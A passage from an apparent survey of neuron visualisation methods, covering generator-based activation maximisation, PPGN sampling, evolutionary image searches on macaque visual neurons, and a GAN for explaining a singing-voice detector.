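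The design is good because the two sets of neurons belong to the same network and share a generator, so differences between their images must come from what the neurons learned. If the generator made every image coherent, naturally coloured and sharp whatever the neuron responded to, the two sets of images would have looked alike. The second network is also a direct test of the debugging idea, since it was trained on the kind of miscoloured photographs that the imagined error would produce.

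However, the generator could draw all three changes. In the two-pixel example, if we reverse the neuron's weights so that it computes $-3x_1 + x_2$, the equal-pixel generator returns two dark pixels instead of two bright ones. The image changes with the neuron, as it should, but the second pixel is still wrong. Similarly, the control experiment shows that the generator can reproduce three particular changes, but it doesn't rule out that the generator hides others.

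*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a study of the visual cortex that used this generator, points out that it can also draw pictures that resemble no object. A generator that turned every code into a convincing photograph might have failed the test with cut-up objects, so the result doesn't necessarily carry over to later, more realistic generators.

All three networks also had CaffeNet's architecture, which this generator inverts, and they learned from the same photographs as the generator, altered or not. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, but Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the control experiment on either. The experiment therefore gives little help in interpreting a strange image for a network of another design.

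The researchers judged the results by eye. They published examples of the training photographs and the synthesised images, but did not count how many images showed the alteration. Asking people to sort an unlabelled mix of the two sets would have been informative. Sorting would probably have been easy for the cut-up photographs, but a slight blur is harder to judge because many images for ordinary neurons are also somewhat soft.

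Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the generator was copying its training photographs. For a sample of synthesised images, they looked for the most similar training photograph of the same class, comparing pixels and then the activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no sign of copying, but the generator could still add typical backgrounds or arrangements without copying any single photograph.

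The relation between image quality and accuracy is harder to interpret. During the first 200,000 steps of CaffeNet's training, the images became clearer as the network became more accurate, which is further evidence that the target network affects the images. In the finished network, however, the images for the 15 classes it recognised least accurately looked as good as those for the 15 it recognised best. Nguyen and colleagues think that the low scores come from near-identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", where a neuron can have learned its object well and still respond less strongly than the neuron for the other class. This is plausible, but it means that a good image is not evidence that the network classifies the object reliably.

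### Whole dogs and patches of fur

The control experiment did not explain why the images for many dog neurons showed only patches of fur, while the image for the "table lamp" neuron showed a complete lamp. The generator might be unable to draw a whole dog, or the dog neurons might respond to fur in any arrangement. Nguyen and colleagues proposed that the difference came from the variety of poses in the training photographs. To test this, they sorted photographs by whether each was canonical, meaning that it showed the whole object in a typical view, such as a dog standing on its feet or a school bus with its wheels and windows visible.

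They chose five classes whose synthesised images were not canonical, and moved the canonical photographs of each into a separate class. They added altered copies of the photographs to bring each of the ten resulting classes to about 1,300 images, then trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The images synthesised for the neurons of the new canonical classes were canonical, including an entire school bus and a standing Irish terrier. Those for the neurons of the remaining photographs' classes resembled the earlier, non-canonical images.

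The generator can draw a whole terrier when the neuron has learned from whole terriers, so the generator probably didn't cause the patches of fur in the dog images.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared how common canonical photographs were in the original training set, for these five classes and for five whose synthesised images had been canonical from the start:

| Images not canonical | Canonical photographs | Images canonical | Canonical photographs |
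|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The pattern fits their explanation, but ten classes chosen for their images are a small sample. Cups and joysticks have almost the same share of canonical photographs but gave opposite results, so that share can't be the whole cause. An object's shape may also matter, or how much the other photographs of it vary.

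The new classes were also an easy test. If 2% of about 1,300 school bus photographs were canonical, the canonical class contained only about 26 different photographs, repeated in altered form. A neuron trained on so few pictures, all so similar, probably has a much narrower preference than most neurons in an ordinary classifier.

### Layout in an ordinary classifier

Both experiments also required the network to learn distinctions that normal training does not. The network with cut-up photographs had to distinguish a whole lamp from a lamp in shuffled quarters, and the network with 1,005 classes had to distinguish a typical view of a school bus from other views. Layout was the main difference between the classes in each pair, so training pushed the neurons to respond to it. An ordinary classifier has no class for cut-up lamps and may recognise a lamp from its parts, wherever they are.

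Nguyen and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion. In earlier work on fooling images, they had suggested that classifiers often ignore the overall structure of objects. After seeing the coherent images from DGN-AM, they argued that the network had captured much of this structure, even in its last layer, and cited the control experiment as evidence that the structure did not come from the generator. But that experiment shows only that the images can reflect layout when a neuron responds to it, not that the "table lamp" neuron in the original CaffeNet responds to layout.

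Tests on photographs give some reason for doubt. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* summarises earlier experiments in which classifiers performed poorly on animal silhouettes and could not classify outline drawings at all. The researchers concluded that the networks used local contours and seemed to have no access to overall shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of layout more directly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They cut photographs from 16 broad categories into a grid, shuffled the pieces, and recorded how much of its accuracy each network kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 83% with a 3 × 3 grid but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. People who saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second kept 97% and 76%. The network seems to need intact object pieces of a certain size, but often doesn't need them in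 the correct arrangement. The quarters in the 2016 experiment were larger than the pieces of a 3 × 3 grid, so an ordinary classifier would probably lose even less accuracy from that kind of cut.

The comparison is indirect because ResNet-50 differs from CaffeNet, and Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than activation. Shuffling the pieces of a lamp may lower the "table lamp" neuron's activation considerably but still leave it higher than that of any other class. The network did lose 17% of its accuracy, which suggests that the arrangement mattered, though the new edges between the pieces may have caused the loss.

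A synthesised image of a whole lamp therefore shows at most that the parts of a lamp activate the neuron. Their correct arrangement may come partly or mainly from the generator, which learned from photographs in which shades sit on top of bases. We could easily check this by cutting the synthesised lamp into pieces, rearranging them and measuring the neuron's activation again.

### Changing the generator

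The opposite approach is to keep the neuron fixed and change the generator. Wang and Ponce (2026) did this in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a study mainly of the visual cortex that also included neurons in artificial networks. They used Dosovitskiy and Brox's older generator and BigGAN, a GAN that produces photorealistic images of single objects. When both were used to reconstruct random photographs, the older generator came much closer to the originals, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the photograph showed.

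For the artificial networks, they ran ten searches per neuron with each generator. The two generators' images for the same neuron were more similar to each other than to images for other neurons, so some of the content depends on the neuron rather than the generator. But the older generator, whose images look much less like photographs, reached higher activations in every layer.

Wang and Ponce attribute this to a preference for texture in artificial networks. Burgert and colleagues dispute that preference, because a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away. The older generator may instead be easier to steer towards whatever activates a neuron. Wang and Ponce rejected this explanation for their brain recordings because it predicts that the older generator would do better everywhere, and in the brain it did not. It did in the artificial networks, so the explanation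 remains open for them.

A second generator would have helped with the two-pixel neuron. Suppose it can only draw images whose second pixel is mid-grey. It returns $(1, 0)$, with an activation of 3. Both generators make the first pixel bright, but their second pixels differ. The activation is higher without a bright second pixel, so the neuron doesn't need one.

Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence if both learned from the same photographs. BigGAN and the older generator were both trained on ImageNet, so both may have learned to put mowers on grass. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues still list whether a given feature comes from the generator or the target network as an open problem. They claim only that their generator can produce a wide variety of images, including unrealistic ones. The edited photograph of the bird is better evidence about a particular feature, because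 removing one thing from a real picture tests its effect without using a generator.

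## Sampling many different images for one neuron

A synthesised image can mislead even when every feature in it comes from the neuron, because it may show only one of several things the neuron responds to. For example, a "grocery store" neuron has to respond to both rows of produce and the shop front seen from the car park, and no single picture looks like both.

Nguyen and colleagues call each kind of preferred input a facet. To find the facets of a class neuron in CaffeNet, they sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class into ten groups by their fc7 activations. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group and started a pixel search from each average. For the "movie theater" neuron, the resulting images showed the seats and stage inside a theater, and the outside by day and by night.

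For hidden neurons, Nguyen and colleagues grouped the 1,000 validation photographs that activated each neuron most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed increasingly, first in rotation and colour and eventually in the kind of object. An image synthesised for one fc6 neuron looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the neuron's top photographs also included whales and sharks. The neuron may respond to anything underwater, or ten groups may have been too few to separate the animals from the divers. The researchers set the number of groups by hand and could not determine how many facets a neuron has.

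Some neurons respond to things with no obvious common theme. *Feature Visualization* shows a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it is common according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. *VITAL* (2025) gives four examples where a recent visualisation method produced a single image that strongly activated unrelated concepts. The method in *DUNE* (2026) uses photographs instead of synthesised images. It collects the image regions that most activate a neuron and looks for separate concepts among them, such as dogs, violins and oceans.

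DGN-AM does not solve this problem, because its runs tend to produce similar images. For the "cardoon" neuron (a cardoon is a thistle-like plant), it repeatedly produced a close-up of the plant on a green background, with two or three flowers seen from slightly different angles. These images resembled the nine photographs with the highest activations, while random photographs of cardoons varied much more. This is expected, since a perfect maximiser would return the same image every time. Different starting points don't reliably help either. In the earlier pixel searches, the search for one hidden neuron produced what looked like a yellow dog whether it started from an image of a photocopier or a truck.

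### From maximising to sampling

In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (PPGN), Nguyen and colleagues replaced the search for the best image with sampling, which aims to produce many images, each about as often as its probability warrants. They started from the joint probability of an image $x$ and a class $y$:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

The classifier supplies the second factor, but the probability of the image itself has to come from somewhere else. For one chosen class $y_c$, the images to sample follow the distribution

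$$p(x \mid y_c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y_c \mid x)}{p(y_c)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The denominator doesn't depend on the image, so it drops out of the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x \mid y_c)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial \log p(y_c \mid x)}{\partial x}.$$

Following this gradient alone would still lead to a single peak. A method called Langevin sampling adds random noise at every step, so that the search keeps moving between probable images. Write $g_{\text{real}}$ and $g_{\text{class}}$ for the two gradients on the right of the last formula, in that order. With a separate multiplier for each part, the update is

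$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1\, g_{\text{real}}(x_t) + \epsilon_2\, g_{\text{class}}(x_t) + \epsilon_3\, z_t.$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards a realistic picture of anything, and the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards the chosen class. The $\epsilon_3$ term adds fresh random noise, $z_t$, which has a standard deviation of 1 before $\epsilon_3$ scales it.

Setting each multiplier to zero shows what it contributes. Without $\epsilon_1$, the update treats all images as equally likely and tends to produce fooling images. Without $\epsilon_2$, it drifts among realistic images of any class. Without $\epsilon_3$, it can settle on one image, and variety then comes only from using different starting points.

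Earlier methods correspond to particular settings of $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3)$. Plain gradient ascent on the class probability is $(0, 1, 0)$. Also shrinking the pixel values slightly towards zero at every step gives $(\lambda, 1, 0)$, where $p(x)$ is a Gaussian centred on zero. DGN-AM uses the same setting but updates the code instead of the image. Blurring and jitter are rough substitutes for the realism term that don't require an explicit formula for $p(x)$. None of these methods adds noise, which helps to explain why their images vary so little.

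Strict Langevin sampling would use one multiplier for both gradients, set the amount of noise from it, and reject some steps. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the three multipliers separately because this worked better. They accepted every step because deciding which steps to reject requires the value of $p(x)$, which they could not compute. Their images are therefore only approximate samples from $p(x \mid y_c)$.

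### A realism term from denoising

The update needs only the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which a denoising autoencoder can estimate. The autoencoder learns to recover each training example from a copy with random noise added. Many originals could have produced a given noisy example, and the best guess is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. This guess lies slightly towards the more common examples, so the correction from the noisy example to the guess points towards higher probability.

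Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that for small noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible reconstruction $R(x)$ satisfies

$$\frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Suppose the data are single numbers that follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. The true gradient at $x = 2$ is $-2/4 = -0.5$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best reconstruction of 2 is 1.882. Dividing the correction of $-0.118$ by the noise variance, 0.25, gives about $-0.47$. Reducing the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 brings the estimate to $-0.499$.

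The proof assumes that the autoencoder has enough capacity and training to reach the best reconstruction, but real autoencoders only approach this. Later work such as *DiG-IN* (2023) visualises neurons with diffusion models, which generate images using a similar denoising step.

### The variants

Nguyen and colleagues compared several sources for the realism term, with DGN-AM as a baseline. PPGN-x changes pixels, and the other methods change the 4,096-number fc6 code.

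| Variant | Source of the realism term | $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Denoising autoencoder for images | $(1, 10^5, 25.6)$ | Images blurred and changed little in hundreds of steps |
| DGN-AM | None | $(0, 1, 10^{-17})$ | Better images, but little change between steps |
| PPGN-h | Separate denoising autoencoder for codes | $(10^{-5}, 1, 10^{-5})$ | Faster change than PPGN-x, but images similar to DGN-AM's |
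| Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder, trained with noise | $(10^{-5}, 1)$, noise as in training | Fastest change and better images |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Generator and encoder, trained without noise | $(10^{-5}, 1, 10^{-17})$ | Best images, slightly slower change |

The joint variants turn the generator $G$ and the encoder $E$ (AlexNet up to fc6) into an autoencoder for codes. Each step generates the image $G(h)$, encodes it and moves the code $h$ towards the result, so the realism term is $E(G(h)) - h$. A code that no natural-looking image would produce should change when it is decoded and re-encoded, and the step corrects it.

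The best variant fits the theory least well. Its autoencoder was never trained on noisy codes, so Alain and Bengio's result doesn't strictly apply, though the generator tolerated added noise of up to 20% of the average fc6 activation. The sampling noise, at $10^{-17}$, is also practically zero. In the derivation, noise keeps the samples varied, but in practice more noise made the images worse and did not necessarily make them change faster.

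The realism term produced the variety instead. In a test on the "planetarium" class, the image hardly changed when $\epsilon_1$ was zero. With a small $\epsilon_1$, it changed from one planetarium to another, and with a large one, it changed through a series of generic images that no longer showed planetariums.

### Quality and diversity

To measure quality, Nguyen and colleagues had Google's Inception network classify the images and counted how often its label matched the intended class. They also computed the Inception score, which is higher when the network classifies each image with high confidence and the images span many classes. For diversity, they measured the similarity between images of the same class and counted the classes that were more varied than the least varied class in ImageNet. They compared PPGN with AC-GAN, a GAN trained to generate images of a requested class.

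| Images | Width in pixels | Intended class recognised | Inception score | Similarity within a class | Sufficiently varied classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| PPGN | 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | not given | not given | 847 of 1,000 |

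PPGN's images were far more recognisable than AC-GAN's, but fell well short of photographs on every measure. Nguyen and colleagues describe the two methods as similarly diverse, based on 829 classes for PPGN and 847 for AC-GAN, but at equal size PPGN had 770. The comparison also omits DGN-AM, PPGN's predecessor, so the evidence that PPGN gives more varied images than DGN-AM is visual.

For "volcano", the sampler ran ten times for 200 steps. Images with a class probability below 0.97 were discarded, and 400 of the rest were picked at random. These showed dormant and erupting volcanoes, with one peak or two, forests or glaciers below, and skies from midday blue to black.

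### Hidden neurons and captions

They also sampled images for a neuron in AlexNet's fifth layer that earlier work had identified as a face detector. The images showed human faces from several angles, dog faces and masks, but also houses with windows like eye sockets and what looked like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. DGN-AM had struggled with face neurons in CaffeNet, so the variety is an advance. The houses also suggest a mistake the network might make, which researchers could test on photographs of houses. Sampling for a second neuron, known to detect text, produced a similarly varied set.

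To generate images from captions, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with LRCN's captioning network, so the $\epsilon_2$ term raised the probability of a whole sentence. The images changed sensibly when the caption specified a blue car instead of a red one, or a pile of oranges instead of oranges. But they were worse than the class images, and some captions produced fooling images. Captions about people and giraffes often failed, perhaps because the generator's training set lacked those categories. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gradients from 10 to 15 words may conflict, that the captioning network is easy to fool, and that the gradient weakens as it passes through many layers.

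### Hartebeest and impala

The derivation also affects what the search should maximise. DGN-AM raises the raw activation, which tends to excite the "hartebeest" and "impala" neurons together. PPGN uses the logarithm of the softmax probability. If $a_i$ is the raw activation for class $i$ and $s_i = e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$ is its probability, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log s_i}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}.$$

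If the classifier gives an image a 50% chance of being a hartebeest and a 50% chance of being an impala, the gradient for "hartebeest" is half the difference between the two raw gradients. A brown coat that raises both activations by 1 leaves the probabilities at 50%, while a feature that raises only the hartebeest activation by 1 increases its probability to 73%. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that impalas had longer horns and yellower skin than hartebeests in DGN-AM's images, as they do in photographs. A search that maximises probability might therefore give the hartebeest shorter horns.

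The usual objection to maximising a class's probability is that the search can raise it by lowering the other classes' scores. This objection comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early study of class images, whose trial with probabilities gave images that were "not visually prominent". Nguyen and colleagues suspect a numerical cause. The gradient of the probability itself is $s_i$ times the gradient above, so if 1,000 classes start out equally likely, it is initially a thousand times smaller. Taking the logarithm removes this factor.

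*Feature Visualization* considers the same explanation, but reports that a mathematically equivalent target that is easier to optimise did not seem better than the raw probability. It also reports that probabilities become usable with a strong generative prior, so PPGN's success with them may be due more to the generator than to the logarithm.

An image that maximises a raw class activation may show something that has no effect on the classifier's decision, because adding the same amount to every class activation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs can therefore produce networks with the same outputs but very different gradients before the softmax.

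Raw activation is still the natural target for finding everything that excites a neuron, not only what distinguishes it from other neurons. For hidden neurons, the choice is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues kept images of faces and text only if the neuron's softmax probability, calculated across the neurons at the same position, was at least 97%. The network doesn't compute this softmax, so the requirement can exclude images that strongly excite the neuron but also excite others at that position.

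### Realistic samples as explanations

The formula for $p(x \mid y_c)$ implies that the neuron may account for little of the variety among the samples. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.99 to a volcano at sunset and 0.98 to one above a glacier. These probabilities are nearly equal, so how often each image appears depends almost entirely on $p(x)$, which reflects how common such pictures were in the training photographs. The sunset image shows that the neuron can be highly active when the sky is red, but not that a red sky raises its activation.

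It is useful to know which variations a neuron tolerates, and a single best image can't show them. The houses are more informative than the sunsets, because there is no particular reason for a model of ordinary photographs to include houses among faces. A missing facet is harder to interpret, because the neuron may not respond to it, the generator may be unable to produce it, or the sampler may never have reached it.

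In the best variant, the neuron term's multiplier is 100,000 times that of the realism term, so its images may depend more on the neuron than true samples from $p(x \mid y_c)$ would. But the generator still limits which images any code can produce, and Nguyen and colleagues chose the multipliers for image quality and diversity. Their control experiment with altered photographs used DGN-AM, which lacks the learned realism term, so it doesn't show how faithfully PPGN depicts preferences for unnatural images. The two terms are also not fully separate when AlexNet is both the encoder and the target network.

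Running the same sampler with $\epsilon_2 = 0$, which removes the neuron term, would help separate the two influences. If red skies were just as common in those samples, there would be no reason to attribute them to the "volcano" neuron.

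## The same generator applied to neurons in the monkey brain

Computing the gradients that DGN-AM and PPGN follow requires knowing every weight of the target network, and nobody has that information about a living brain. An electrode in a monkey's visual cortex picks up only spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, and their number varies even when the monkey sees the same picture again. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) therefore searched the codes of the fc6 generator without gradients, using a method they called XDREAM.

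In principle, one could estimate the gradient by changing each of the code's 4,096 numbers one at a time and recording the response. But a single step would take more than 4,000 presentations, or about 14 to 20 minutes at the pace of these experiments, and the variation in spikes would hide most of the tiny differences. A genetic algorithm avoids this because it only has to select the images in a batch that gave the stronger responses. Other researchers had already used one to vary three-dimensional shapes in experiments on monkey neurons, but the generator can produce a much wider range of images.

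### One generation

During an experiment, the monkey looks at a small spot on a screen and gets drops of water or juice for keeping its gaze there. The images cover the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field in which it responds. The search starts from 40 codes that produce blurry grey textures, and every generation goes through the same steps:

1. The generator turns the 40 codes into 40 images.
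2. The monkey sees each image once for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds. Reference images of faces, body parts, places and simple drawings appear among them.
3. An electrode records the neuron's spikes. An image's score is the firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after it appears, minus the background rate in the first 60 milliseconds.
4. The ten codes with the highest scores pass unchanged into the next generation.
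5. The algorithm makes 30 new codes by recombination. Each has two parents, one contributing 75% and the other 25%.
6. Each number in a new code has a 25% chance of mutating, which changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.75.

Codes with higher scores are more likely to become parents. If $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which a code's score exceeds the generation's average, its probability of being chosen is

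$$p_i = \frac{e^{0.5 z_i}}{\sum_j e^{0.5 z_j}}.$$

A code that scores two standard deviations above the average is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. This fairly mild selection suits noisy recordings, where a good image can get a low score by chance. Scores that are high by chance also matter less, because the monkey sees the ten surviving images again in the next generation.

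A search ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the spot.

### Firing rates

Most of the experiments were in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to objects, faces or scenes. Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in the IT of six macaques, including some repeats at the same site. In each search, they recorded from either a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons whose signals the electrode could not separate.

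The response to the synthesised images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 searches. The average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. Responses to the reference images changed little over the same period, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable.

The comparison with natural images is less one-sided. In each experiment, the researchers compared the strongest response to an evolved image with the strongest response to a reference image. The difference was significant in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. The reference sets contained either 108 or 2,550 images, far fewer than the 1.4 million photographs that Xiao and Kreiman could run through an artificial network, so some of these neurons may well respond more strongly to photographs that weren't tested.

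The strongest of many single responses is also partly due to luck. For one neuron, Ri-10, the researchers checked this two days after the search by showing the best image from each of the 210 generations again, 10 to 12 times each. Images from later generations still produced stronger responses than those from earlier ones.

### What the evolved images contained

Three image searches for neuron Ri-10, run on different days, all produced a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller round pink or brown region with dark spots. The monkey also saw 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that most activated the neuron showed a monkey's head and torso. The resemblance in the synthesised images is easy to see once one knows this, but they are not recognisable monkeys.

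Other sites gave similar partial matches. For a site that responded to monkey faces, the generator produced a tan area with two large black dots side by side and a lighter area below. For a site that responded to scenes, it produced straight-edged shapes. Some results, such as a small black square, didn't clearly resemble any object.

At one site in a monkey called Ge, the evolved images looked somewhat like a person who cared for the animals every day, wearing a protective mask and gown. Photographs of this person activated the site slightly more than the evolved images, by about four spikes per second. However, the search had produced a similar figure starting from grey textures, without using the photographs.

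Nobody knows which images IT neurons respond to most strongly, so Ponce and colleagues also tested the method where more is known. In CaffeNet's first layer, the best image for each unit follows directly from its weights, and the evolved images resembled it. In a seventh monkey, they ran six searches at four sites in the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. They measured each site's preferred angle separately with striped patterns. The angles in the evolved images had an average correlation of 0.59 with these measurements, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the data.

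Some features clearly came from the generator. The researchers identified a patch to the right of the centre as an artefact because it appeared with the same shape and position in many different images, including some from simulated searches. In most of the monkeys, the recorded neurons were in the right hemisphere, which mainly receives signals from the left half of the visual field. The left half of the image is therefore better evidence about these neurons than the right half, which the generator has to fill with something.

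### Predicting responses to photographs

If an evolved image shows what a neuron responds to, photographs that resemble it should also activate the neuron. Ponce and colleagues tested this in three monkeys, with three or four searches in each. After a search, they compared the final image with a large collection of photographs, using fc6 activations in AlexNet to measure similarity. They picked the ten most similar photographs, ten of intermediate similarity and the ten least similar, and showed them to the monkey in the same session.

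The evolved images gave the strongest responses, followed by the photographs most similar to them. From one group of photographs to the next, the response fell by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. This is better evidence than a resemblance people notice by eye, because the neuron could have failed to respond to the photographs. A close match between the generator and its target, which was a worry with CaffeNet, is also a less likely explanation here, because nobody designed the neuron or trained it on ImageNet.

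The test does not identify which feature a neuron responds to. Photographs with similar fc6 activations may share colours, textures and shapes with the evolved image, and any of these could account for the response. The preference may also be quite specific, since in two monkeys, changes in position, size and rotation altered the rank order of neurons' responses more for evolved images than for natural ones.

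### Comparing search algorithms

Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two other gradient-free methods on artificial neurons. One estimated the gradient from small changes to the code, and the other, natural evolution strategies, adjusted a distribution of codes. Without noise, both did better than the genetic algorithm in CaffeNet's fc6 and output layers but worse in earlier layers.

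Adding random variation like that of real neurons, with about 20 spikes for a good image, changed the ranking of the methods. The genetic algorithm then did at least as well as the others in every layer tested, while the method that estimated the gradient often failed to find good images. Even with only five spikes for a good image, the genetic algorithm found images that activated around half of the neurons more strongly than any ImageNet photograph did, except in the output layer.

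Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, found a better method by testing 12 algorithms on artificial neurons, with 3,000 presentations per search. The best was covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), which draws new codes from a normal distribution, moves its centre towards the highest-scoring codes, and adjusts its size and shape during the search. On average, CMA reached 70% of each neuron's highest known activation, compared with 14% for random codes.

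In a second comparison, CMA reached higher activations than the genetic algorithm, by 96% without noise and by 46% with strong noise. The researchers then ran 14 paired experiments in two monkeys. Neither algorithm raised the firing rate in two experiments. In the other 12, a faster version of CMA ended with a firing rate 44% higher than the genetic algorithm's, close to the simulated result for strong noise.

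Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because Wang and Ponce adjusted the settings of the CMA version but kept the genetic algorithm's 2019 settings, which Ponce and colleagues had not extensively optimised. Still, the gap suggests that many of the 2019 searches stopped well short of the strongest response the generator's images could have produced. In AlexNet's output layer with strong noise, the genetic algorithm reached 23% of the highest known activation, and the faster version of CMA reached 33%.

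CMA succeeded mainly because it searched locally and took steps that turned the code by smaller and smaller angles. The adjustable shape of the cloud was less important. A search can succeed with fewer presentations than the code has numbers because most directions in the code hardly affect the image, and about 500 dimensions capture nearly all of the variation.

### Two generators on the same neurons

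Wang and Ponce did most of their 2026 comparison of the fc6 generator and BigGAN on monkey neurons. They ran two CMA searches for each site, one per generator, and mixed the images so that both searches ran under the same recording conditions. After excluding short or unstable sessions, they had 154 pairs of searches from two macaques. The sites were in V1, V4 (an intermediate visual area) and posterior IT. They counted a search as successful if it raised the firing rate significantly above its starting level.

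| Area | Successful with the fc6 generator | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN probably did poorly at the V1 sites because it tends to generate whole objects, which are a poor match for V1 neurons. A researcher who had only BigGAN might have concluded instead that these sites had no preferred image.

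In posterior IT, the two generators' final images evoked similar firing rates but often looked very different. At one site, the fc6 generator produced a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature with a similarly curved neck, standing on grass. The curve probably activated the site, and BigGAN probably supplied the rest of the bird and the grass. Across all the sites, however, the shared content was hard to detect. The similarity between the two generators' images, computed with an artificial network, was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites.

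The experiment also tested whether a search reaches a peak or stops before getting there. After BigGAN searches, the researchers changed the final code in small steps along 10 to 20 directions and recorded the responses. At a peak, the response should fall on both sides of the final code. After searches that had raised firing strongly, the response fell on both sides along 52% of the directions that affected it, and rose or fell steadily along 12%. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%.

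Many of the successful searches had thus come close to a local peak, but a higher one could exist elsewhere. Xiao and Kreiman found signs of this in artificial neurons, where different starting codes led to different images with similar activations. In later layers, codes halfway between two solutions gave weaker activations than either solution. The images that strongly activate a neuron may form separate groups, or a single curved group, in which case the midpoint between two solutions can fall outside it.

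### Models of the brain and diffusion models

Another way to get a gradient is to build a model of the neuron. The researcher records the neuron's responses to many photographs, fits an artificial network to predict them, and runs activation maximisation on the network. Ponce and colleagues tried this at two sites in one monkey, searching both pixels and codes. The evolved images activated the sites more strongly than the model-based ones. The model predicted responses to natural images reasonably well, but its predictions were too low for the evolved images and too high for the images made to excite the model. A search that maximises a model's output also finds images whose responses the model overestimates, much as a pixel search finds fooling images.

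The approach has worked in another study, so the results from the two sites do not show that it fails in general. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) optimised images on a model built from an ordinary pretrained network, then showed some of them to people during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small volumes of brain tissue instead of single neurons. The images reliably raised responses in the targeted regions.

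*Diffusion Models for Computational Neuroimaging*, a 2025 survey, describes BrainDiVE, which generates images with a diffusion model and steers each denoising step with the gradient of a model that predicts fMRI responses. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used BrainDiVE to make 200 images for each targeted brain region. For each region, the five images with the highest predicted responses showed the kinds of object that earlier research had linked to it. But the same model guided and ranked the images, so this result does not measure how strongly they would activate the brain.

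*Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) steered a diffusion model using existing recordings from IT in two macaques, who had seen 5,760 grey images of objects. *STSBench* (2026) used diffusion for the opposite task, reconstructing the image a monkey saw from the firing rates of many neurons. This is closer to decoding a layer than to activation maximisation.

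Wang and Ponce recommend trying diffusion models in experiments like theirs, where live responses guide the search. A suitable model would need to produce good images that also change smoothly with the code, so that a search could improve them within the few thousand noisy responses that one session provides.

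## GANs trained on sound and on medical scans

The fc6 generator produces colour pictures, so it is no use for studying a network whose input is sound. In *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary GAN on pop music and used it to study a network that detects singing.

### A singing-voice detector

The target network has eight layers and takes a spectrogram as input. A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brighter points where there is more energy. Each input covers 1.6 seconds and contains 115 × 80 = 9,200 numbers. A single output neuron gives the probability that someone is singing at the middle of the excerpt. The network's error rate on new songs is about 8%.

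The detector was trained on 61 songs, and the GAN was trained on a separate collection of pop music. The GAN's generator turns a code of 128 numbers into a spectrogram. It was trained independently of the target network, unlike the generator in DGN-AM, which was trained to invert a classifier, so a researcher could use it without retraining for any other network that takes the same kind of spectrogram.

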